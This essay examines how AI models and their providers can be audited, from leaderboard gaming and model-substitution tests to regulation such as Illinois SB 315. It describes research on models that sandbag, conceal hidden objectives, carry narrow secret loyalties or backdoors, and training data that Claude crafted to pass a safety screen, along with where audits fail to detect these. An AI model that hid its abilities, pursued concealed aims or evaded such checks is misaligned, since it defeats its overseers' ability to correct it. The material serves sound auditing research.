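*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. A company could test many variants and publish only the best result. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena match data, which could help them train models to suit its voters. The paper recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena.

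Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its systems could handle, that larger companies simply developed more models, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It also disputed the size of the advantage, which it put at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. It agreed to label retired models more clearly. If a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

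Arena's reply deals well with the effect of luck on scores. If a provider enters 27 identical variants and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of matches, although it can raise a model several places where many models have similar scores. New votes will remove this error, because the winning variant was no better than the others.

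But variants usually differ, and a company can pick the one Arena's voters like most. New votes will confirm that choice, even if voters like a chatty style that makes the model no better at reading insurance policies. Arena considers this harmless because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but that is true only if voters' tastes match what buyers need. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, and users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may have been because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave the public.

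The rankings now matter financially to Arena as well as to the companies it ranks. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also sells detailed evaluations, based on its visitors' feedback, to AI developers whose models it ranks. Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, and it has added a ranking that checks, among other things, whether models falsely claim to have finished a task.

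## Tests of what auditors can detect

Arena's votes show which answers visitors prefer, but the insurer needs to check that the model it rents is the one the provider advertised, that the model has no hidden aim, that its feedback has not been corrupted and that nobody has altered the records. In an audit, someone independent of the provider checks such claims against evidence. What auditors can detect depends partly on what evidence they can see.

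| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Ask questions and read the answers | Any customer |
| Log probabilities | See how likely each word was, according to the model | Customers of some providers |
| Weights | Run a private copy and examine its internal activity | The provider, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Permission to train | Train a copy further and watch how it changes | The provider, or anyone if the weights are open |
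| Training data and logs | Read what the model learned from and how it changed | The provider |

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. For example, an auditor who never types a backdoor's trigger will miss the backdoor. But some claims about a model are much easier to check from outside than others.

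### "This is the model you were promised"

A provider can save money by quietly sending some requests to a smaller model. It can also quantise the promised model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits so that they need less computing power. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such changes from text alone. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider's API and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same character. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. The distance between the sources is

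D = S(copy, copy) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(copy, API)

where S is the average number of matches in a pair. If all three averages are 12, D is 0. If answers from different sources match in only 10 places, D is 4. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates D many times. If random piles rarely differ by as much as 4, the API is probably running something else.

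In simulations with about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's model about as much as some entirely different models do. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

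A failed test doesn't prove that a company is dishonest, because the cause could be quantisation, a hidden watermark or a bug, and the answers may be just as good. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change a model's outputs.

A dishonest provider could choose to cheat on only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantised model, Gao's test flagged the mixture no more often than it flagged the original model by mistake. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantised models from the originals, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity could make a model answer "Who are you?" falsely. Quantisation barely changed benchmark scores. One Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test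 fell from 78.2% to 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the insurer would do better to use its own unpublished questions.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for partial substitution. Honest providers differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and a test has to tolerate this. After allowing for such differences, adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao's, had no power to detect a provider that substituted 10% of short answers. The new test has the trusted copy read each answer and measures how surprising it finds the text:

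z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives it, H is the expected value of s at that point, and σ² is the variance of s. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with an expected s of 1 and a variance of 1. The total should be 100, give or take 10, so a total of 135 gives a z of 3.5. The auditor first adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores for the whole batch average roughly zero, which corrects for most harmless differences in settings. Answers that still score above 3 may come from another model, and the auditor raises an alarm if there are too many of them.

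With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. But in one setting, the test completely missed the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. This is a significant gap because an older release is a likely substitute for a provider that wants to cut costs.

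A cooperative provider can make the check much stricter by sharing the seed, a number that sets the random part of the model's word choices. An auditor who runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed should get nearly the same answer, word for word. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a substituted model is much harder to conceal from this test than from one that only compares statistical patterns.

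All these comparisons need a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can still check whether a model has changed over time. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. They asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared the averages of 24 requests with those of the next 24. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

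They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two companies replied to questions about suspected changes, but neither would give details, and one said it made changes regularly.

This method can't distinguish a new type of chip from a poisoned update. The insurer could still rerun its private questions about exclusions after an alarm, if it can get the log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that didn't in March 2025.

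The risk of substitution is probably greatest when customers reach a model through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints from three of these services, 11 failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers to special prompts. On medical questions, accuracy for a Gemini model was 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the test gives only probable identifications and doesn't establish that a reseller meant to deceive anyone. An endpoint that passes the test could also serve a different model a month later.

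Identity tests also can't show whether the promised model is trustworthy. If a claims-management firm poisoned the model before its release, the trusted copy will recommend claims managers too, and D will be 0.

### "The model has no hidden aim"

Researchers test methods for finding hidden aims by running auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret behaviour and another tries to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. Only one team had this restricted access, so its failure might be partly due to skill or luck, but it fits Casper's argument.

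Later games gave less encouraging evidence that access helps auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one on sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors were given five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, they judged only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three of the others, which had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

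Training a model on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A provider that only wants to know what its model can do may not need that proof, so Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution, even though it doesn't reliably detect sandbagging. They also warn that it may work less well on a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons than on their sandbaggers, which people built deliberately.

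These games involved few models, and nobody can replay one fairly after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
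|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automatically generated text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a method that alters internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool made the model continue raw text outside its usual role as an assistant. This requires more control over the model's input than a chat window allows, but not access to the weights. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models. Using one such tool, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 through chat alone. On the hardest models, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and then trained with KTO not to admit it, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

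The agent often had good evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. For example, it saw summaries describing a model that became increasingly excitable and concluded that the model was sycophantic. Better investigators may therefore learn more from the same access. Results also varied with the behaviour. The agent reliably noticed flattery in ordinary conversation, but through chat alone it identified a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64 attempts. That habit would do more harm than flattery to someone asking whether a burst pipe is covered.

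Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, and almost never otherwise. Even scripted questions that described these conditions detected nothing unless they named the politician. When they did, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model.

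Auditors who know what to look for can also get false alarms. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the conditions, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations, compared with 70% for the same model without the secret training. Auditors therefore need a clean version of the model for comparison, which an insurer renting a closed model cannot get.

Together, these studies support Casper's claim that querying is not enough, but they give little reason to think that access to the weights would be enough either. Training data may be more useful. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble, and it picked out poisoned ones. It became less precise as they reduced the poisoned share of the data from 12.5% to about 3%, which is still much more than a real attack might use.

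### "The feedback is clean"

An auditor who has the provider's feedback records will usually have too many to read, so the natural approach is to check a random sample. If a fraction q of the records are poisoned, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of records are poisoned, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if only 100 records in 10 million are poisoned, or 0.001%, the auditor needs a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance. At one minute per record, reading that sample would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years' work for one person. An attacker may not need more poisoned records when the dataset is larger, so collecting more honest feedback can make poisoning harder to detect without making it harder to carry out.

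The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned record. If the auditor spots only one in ten, the sample has to grow to about three million records. If the auditor spots one in 100, even reading all 10 million records gives a 63% chance of noticing any poisoning. Such low detection rates are a realistic concern with ratings, because a false thumbs-up looks much like a genuine one, and only the pattern across hundreds of accounts would suggest a campaign.

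An AI screener could read every record, but if it wrongly flagged one honest record in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 poisoned records, 99% of the records it flagged would be honest, and somebody would have to sort through them. It may also share blind spots with the model it protects, as AI judges do.

An auditor who knows which subject was targeted needs to sample far fewer records. Suppose all 100 poisoned records are about burst pipes and the dataset contains 10,000 records on that subject. Within this group q is 1%, so 300 records are enough again. Lamerton and Roger's questions similarly worked only when they named the right politician. The insurer could reasonably ask an auditor to check feedback about home insurance, but an auditor with no idea of the target would have to sample 300 records from every subject. If the dataset covers 1,000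 equally large subjects, that brings the total back to 300,000.

Even with a perfect sample, auditors could miss harmful data that looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude try to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Unlike most outside attackers, Claude could practise against the screen, and it wrote whole training records instead of giving ratings. Still, the experiment shows that a dataset can be unsafe to train on even if every record in it has been approved. Clarke and colleagues' result with number lists supports this, since the lists produced a backdoor only when combined with ordinary data.

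A provider could therefore test the effect of the data as well as its contents. It could train one copy of the model with a month's feedback and another without it, then compare their answers on a private set of questions. The comparison would reveal a change in behaviour even if every record looked harmless. However, it would miss a backdoor if none of the questions contained the trigger, and it would require an extra training run each time.

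### "The records are unaltered"

If a dispute arises over what the chatbot told a customer in March, or which ratings went into an update, the auditor needs records that nobody has secretly edited. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to reveal edits. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing even one letter gives a completely different code. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up in entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later entry.

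A provider that controls the whole log can do that, so someone outside the provider has to keep a copy of the latest hash. The provider might send it to an auditor every night. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, the auditor can confirm that one record belongs to a set of 10 million with about 24 hashes instead of reading the whole set.

Liu and colleagues want to spread this job across a blockchain, a log that several organisations keep copies of. A recorder saves the system's inputs, outputs and use of outside tools, and five small programs on the blockchain manage the records. One registers the identities of the people, companies and models involved. The other four track the data the system retrieves, its operations, the checks on its answers, and who deserves a reward. The participants can vote on whether an answer was appropriate. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to change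 all the later ones, and the other organisations would notice.

The blockchain could show that a record had not changed since somebody entered it, but not that the record was true when entered. If the provider's recorder enters the wrong model version, every organisation will preserve the mistake. The blockchain also would not reveal a complaint that the provider never entered. Customers could catch some omissions by keeping signed receipts for their own conversations, though few would do so.

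The design also uses votes to improve the model, so a group of dishonest voters could poison the feedback, and the blockchain would preserve their votes along with everyone else's. Liu and colleagues allow for different voting rules, including one vote per token, which would favour whoever held the most tokens. They had not built a prototype, so there are no figures for cost or speed. For a single provider and a few auditors, an ordinary log with its hashes stored elsewhere would offer much the same protection against tampering. A blockchain makes more sense when many companies contribute records and none of them trusts the others to keep the log.

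Secure hardware can address part of the problem of false entries. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't alter, then sign a statement of which code and weights they loaded. This is called attestation. An auditor could examine a model privately and publish the hash of its weights, and the insurer's software could check that the chips answering its customers reported the same hash. The software would then detect a provider swapping in a cheaper model, even on one request in 20.

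Cai and colleagues measured how much secure hardware slows a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the hardware reduced the amount of text produced per second by about 3% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. This slowdown looks acceptable, but the provider has to agree to the arrangement and run software that outsiders can inspect. The insurer must also trust the company that made the chip.

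Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the chip maker. The provider publishes a code that commits it to certain weights, then produces a mathematical proof that a given answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. However, the proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that a 2024 system takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. That is much faster, and for a much larger model, but still far too slow for a live chat.

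The insurer could ask for proofs afterwards, on a random sample. If it picked 20 of the day's 2,000 answers and each proof took five minutes, the proofs would take 100 minutes. A provider that had used a cheaper model for 10% of answers would have an 88% chance of being unable to prove at least one of the 20. Proofs for larger models would take longer, and companies are unlikely to offer them unless customers or regulators insist.

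Attestation and proofs can establish which weights produced an answer, but not what the model learned during training. If those weights contain a backdoor, the chip's attestation will still be accurate, because it only verifies that those weights are running.

### Faults that arise between components

A product may not work properly even if every component passes its own audit. Suppose a customer tells the insurer's chatbot that the family went away on 3 March and found a burst pipe on 20 April. The insurer's filter removes both dates because dates can help to identify people, so the model has no indication that the house was empty for more than 30 days. For a year this does no harm, because the model always asks how long the customer was away. Then the provider updates the model so that it asks fewer questions, and the chatbot starts wrongly telling such customers that they are covered.

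The filter removes personal details, as it should. The updated model reads exclusions correctly when it has the dates, and users in the provider's tests may well prefer its shorter conversations. The fault occurs only when the filter and the updated model are used together, as with the GPT-4o changes that OpenAI had tested separately.

Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way such effects build up, and argue that current audits are badly suited to finding them. Audits of models mostly measure abilities on standard tests, or examine one component while keeping the others fixed. Auditors of finished products look at the answers, so they might catch the mistake about the burst pipe but would struggle to explain it. They could easily blame the model, since it changed most recently, and never look at the filter.

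Openness only partly solves this. An auditor could study an open-weight model for months without learning that another company's software had deleted the dates. Components can also cancel each other out. A provider's safety rule may override the insurer's instructions in some conversations but not others, and neither company may know when this happens.

To find these faults, Neumann and Singh suggest following data through the points where components meet and testing how the system behaves in different configurations. They propose these as research directions and report no experiments, so nobody can yet say how many more faults such audits would find. Software testers can limit the work by covering every pair of versions instead of every combination. A chatbot with four components and three possible versions of each has 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair. Testing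 those nine would expose a clash between this filter and this update, as long as at least one test conversation included dates. It could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions are combined.

AI agents make this harder because they may choose their tools while they work. An auditor can test the combinations that seem likely, but an agent may later find an outside service that nobody had considered. Records of what each component received and passed on would at least let somebody reconstruct what happened. For the burst pipe, they would show that the dates went into the filter but did not come out. An auditor working only for the provider would not see that part of the record, and one working only for the insurer could not see what had changed in the model. The two companies would therefore have to give the same auditor access to their systems.

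## What users ask of audits and what current rules require

Even if the insurer and its provider gave one auditor access to both their systems, few customers would read the report. The rest would see at most a seal next to the chat window. Researchers have asked people whether outside checks would make them trust AI more, and have shown them seals to test whether the seals increase their trust.

### What people say they want

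Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They asked whether each of eight safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed. The most popular safeguard was a right to keep one's own data out of the system, at 86%. Six others, including monitoring for accuracy and clear responsibility when something goes wrong, got between 82% and 84%. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%.

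These figures probably overstate how much the safeguards matter to respondents. They include people who only somewhat agreed, the statements mentioned no cost, and people tend to agree with a list of sensible-sounding proposals. The lower figure for third parties may therefore be more informative than the high average. The survey gives no reason for the lower figure, but the statement did not identify the third party. KPMG, which sells audits, helped to fund the survey, though the university's researchers ran it independently and the result does not favour auditors.

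The most popular safeguard would also do less than people might expect, because other people's ratings can still change the answers they get.

Wariness doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. In the same survey, 54% were wary of trusting it, while 66% used it regularly. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 48% had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into public AI tools. People may reasonably use a tool for its benefits while wanting better protection, but a provider can evidently attract many users without earning their trust.

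About 84% of respondents said that laws or policies on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI, but 83% did not know of any that applied in their country. Laws can't reassure people who don't know they exist, even if those laws protect them.

### Experiments with labels

Surveys like this one ask people to predict their own reactions. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, instead compared people's ratings of AI systems with and without a label. Their 302 participants matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated both from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, which companies can earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again, imagining that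 they had the label.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Scharowski et al. call these effects small to medium. But all the participants saw the label, and between the two ratings they were asked whether it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Many could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label would have shown how much of the increase came from the label itself.

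Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, avoided this problem by showing each group of participants a different adviser. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it the adviser should invest. One group got an automated adviser with no quality mark, another got one with a certificate from the testing organisation TÜV, a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and the fourth got a certified human adviser.

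Neither the certificate nor the proof made people trust the automated adviser more. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.16 with no quality mark, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and these differences could also easily be chance. But people's answers varied so much that the study could have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the proof changing the average investment by anything from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase.

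The wording may help explain why the two experiments disagree. Tausch and colleagues, who called their adviser FinBot, told the certified group that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", a kind of warning that few real seals carry. They gave the proof group a similar warning about what the proof left out.

One clear effect of the proof was that people who read about it felt they better understood how the adviser worked, scoring 3.30 out of 5 compared with 2.95 for those who saw no quality mark. Yet the extra text mostly described how somebody had checked the adviser and explained little about how it picked investments.

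Later in the experiment, participants learned that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year. This affected their trust far more than any certificate had, even though a poor adviser can look good in a rising market.

Neither experiment involved real money or a working AI system, so both measured what people said they would do. These results don't establish that a seal would change how customers use the insurer's chatbot.

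The effect of a label also seems to depend on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind them. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award labels, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. The preference for government may not hold everywhere, since Gillespie and colleagues found that at least half of people in the United States, Japan, Italy and several other countries lacked confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest.

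*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best for systems people already find moderately trustworthy. The Swiss results fit this theory, since trust rose most for the high-stakes uses, which started near the middle of the scale. But ratings that start lower also have more room to rise.

### Reassurance and warranted trust

A label can make people feel safer, but their trust is warranted only if they have good evidence that the system will do what they need. Tausch and colleagues similarly distinguish between perceived and actual trustworthiness, and say the aim is to make the two match. When they don't match, people avoid useful systems or rely on bad ones.

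How much trust an audit warrants depends largely on how often it catches faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbots have a hidden fault in the way they read exclusions, and every chatbot that passes the audit, including all the sound ones, gets a seal. If the auditor catches 90% of the faulty chatbots, 910 pass and 10 of them are faulty, so a customer who sees the seal has about a 1% chance of using a faulty one. If the auditor catches only 10%, 990 pass and 90 of them are faulty. The customer sees the same seal, but the risk is about 9%, barely lower than the 10% without an audit. A 10% detection rate is realistic for some hidden aims and for poisoned feedback.

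People may also misread what a seal covers. Tausch and colleagues cite 1999 research on WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal certified a shop's business and security practices, but shoppers who saw it expected better products. Customers could similarly take a data-security seal on the insurer's chatbot to mean that its answers about burst pipes are correct. Scharowski et al. also interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label, and only two correctly understood what its "fair user interaction" category covers. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust".

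A seal with weak checks may even attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal, and will apply for one if the checks are easy to pass.

Auditors usually reply that an audit covers only particular claims over a particular period. That is fair, and stating the scope clearly would help. But in the German experiment, labels with honest warnings did not increase trust, so a company that wants a seal for marketing may prefer one that leaves its limits vague.

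Auditors can also argue that even a limited audit finds some faults, and that customers benefit when the company fixes them, even if they never see a seal. I think this is the better defence, though it depends on what the company does after the audit. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, which the industry group Cloud Security Alliance published in June 2026, tells auditors to check that the company has fixed earlier findings and tested the model again.

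Scharowski et al. point out another weakness of voluntary labels: customers can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed an audit or was never audited. A law requiring every large provider to publish its audit results would remove this ambiguity.

### What Illinois auditors will check

Most AI laws so far have relied on companies to describe their own precautions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report serious incidents. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other two laws has an equivalent requirement.

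Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three use much the same definitions and thresholds, and DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard for transparency emerging. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork. The deadlines for developers to report a critical safety incident do differ, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

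The Illinois audits will apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They concern catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute to it in one of these ways:

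- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Few of the things that could go wrong with the insurer's chatbot meet this definition. An outage doesn't, and neither does an update that makes the model flatter people, as an update to GPT-4o did. Even if a poisoned model gave advice that cost homeowners $2 billion, the loss would not count unless it happened in one of the listed ways.

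The auditor also checks each company partly against its own promises. The developer writes and publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks and has to follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the law and describes any material departures. This is a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says, but a company could pass by following a modest framework.

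The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which might indirectly help ordinary users. If one employee can change a model without review, as somebody did with Grok's instructions in 2025, that weakness affects answers about insurance as well as weapons.

This kind of audit may not reassure people much even if it works. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports an experiment in which people considering high-risk uses trusted certificates for the AI application itself more than those for how a company develops or manages its AI. The Illinois audit is closer to the second kind.

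### Independence, access and publication

In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to keep a client still has a reason to avoid harsh findings, and the law doesn't limit how many years the same auditor may serve.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The law doesn't specifically mention access to the model's weights or permission to train a copy, so a developer might argue that neither is necessary to check compliance.

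Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why. The report must describe the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest, which would help the insurer judge how thorough the audit was. If a company skips the audit, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law gives users no right to sue over violations.

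The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on testing the models themselves. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most powerful models, signatories agree to have independent outside experts evaluate the model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. They send full reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

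An annual audit may also be too infrequent. A provider that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor can, would release about 1,750 versions between audits. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent certifiers. The experts wanted checks tied to updates, while the lay users preferred annual ones.

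The experts' preference makes more sense for models that change often, although no auditor could examine 1,750 versions by hand. An auditor could instead examine the release process once a year and choose a set of private tests that every new version has to pass. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) partly match this approach, calling for an independent assessment at least once a year and further audits after significant changes such as retraining. The guidelines are voluntary, so a provider can decline the extra audits.

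### Rules on keeping a service running

The three state laws and the EU code do not require a provider to keep a model available or to warn customers before withdrawing it. They would not have helped the insurer during the 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5.

Financial regulation addresses some of these issues. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, contrasts rules about whether an AI system is fit to rely on with rules about whether a service can continue when the system fails. A chatbot could be accurate, fair and well documented, and still leave customers without service if its only provider fails and the company can't quickly replace it.

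Under the UK's operational resilience rules, financial firms must identify their important business services and set a limit on tolerable disruption to each. They must also map what each service depends on and show that they could stay within the limit in severe but plausible conditions. For example, the insurer might decide that customers should never go more than four hours without a way to report a burst pipe. If its chatbot handles those reports, the insurer would have to plan for losing the model, and after June 2026 it would be hard to call a long withdrawal implausible. The insurer would also have to test whether its telephone lines or second provider could cope.

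The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed similar duties since January 2025. When a financial firm relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical function, the contract must include an exit plan and rights to inspect and audit the supplier. An insurer could use these rights to have an auditor inspect its AI provider, though a small insurer may struggle to make a giant provider cooperate.

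These duties fall on the insurer, which can't fix its provider's data centres. The UK's rules on critical third parties are meant to cover the provider itself, but they bind only companies that the Treasury has designated. The Treasury can designate a company whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then supervise that company's services to the sector directly, including how it handles incidents and changes to its systems. In July 2026, Shelby reported that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be among those designated.

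Both kinds of rule deal less well with wrong answers. Shelby points out that continuity limits usually measure how long a service is down, so a model that keeps answering on time but gets steadily worse would not breach them. The proposed remedy is to set limits for this kind of failure too.

The insurer could do this with its weekly check of 500 answers. Suppose it will tolerate errors in 1% of answers. At that rate, staff would find about five errors per sample on average, and 12 or more in fewer than one week in 100. If an update raised the error rate to 4%, they would find at least 12 in about 98% of weeks. The insurer could treat 12 errors as a failure of the service and switch to its fallback, as it would in an outage. This would detect the sort of decline that a duration limit misses, though not a rare backdoor.

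### Rules on the security of feedback

None of the laws above specifically requires a provider to test whether outsiders can change its model through ratings. The closest provision in Illinois concerns protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. It would clearly cover someone who broke in and edited the weights. It may not cover false ratings, because the provider itself feeds them into training and could argue that it authorised the modification. Even an unauthorised change to the weights is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

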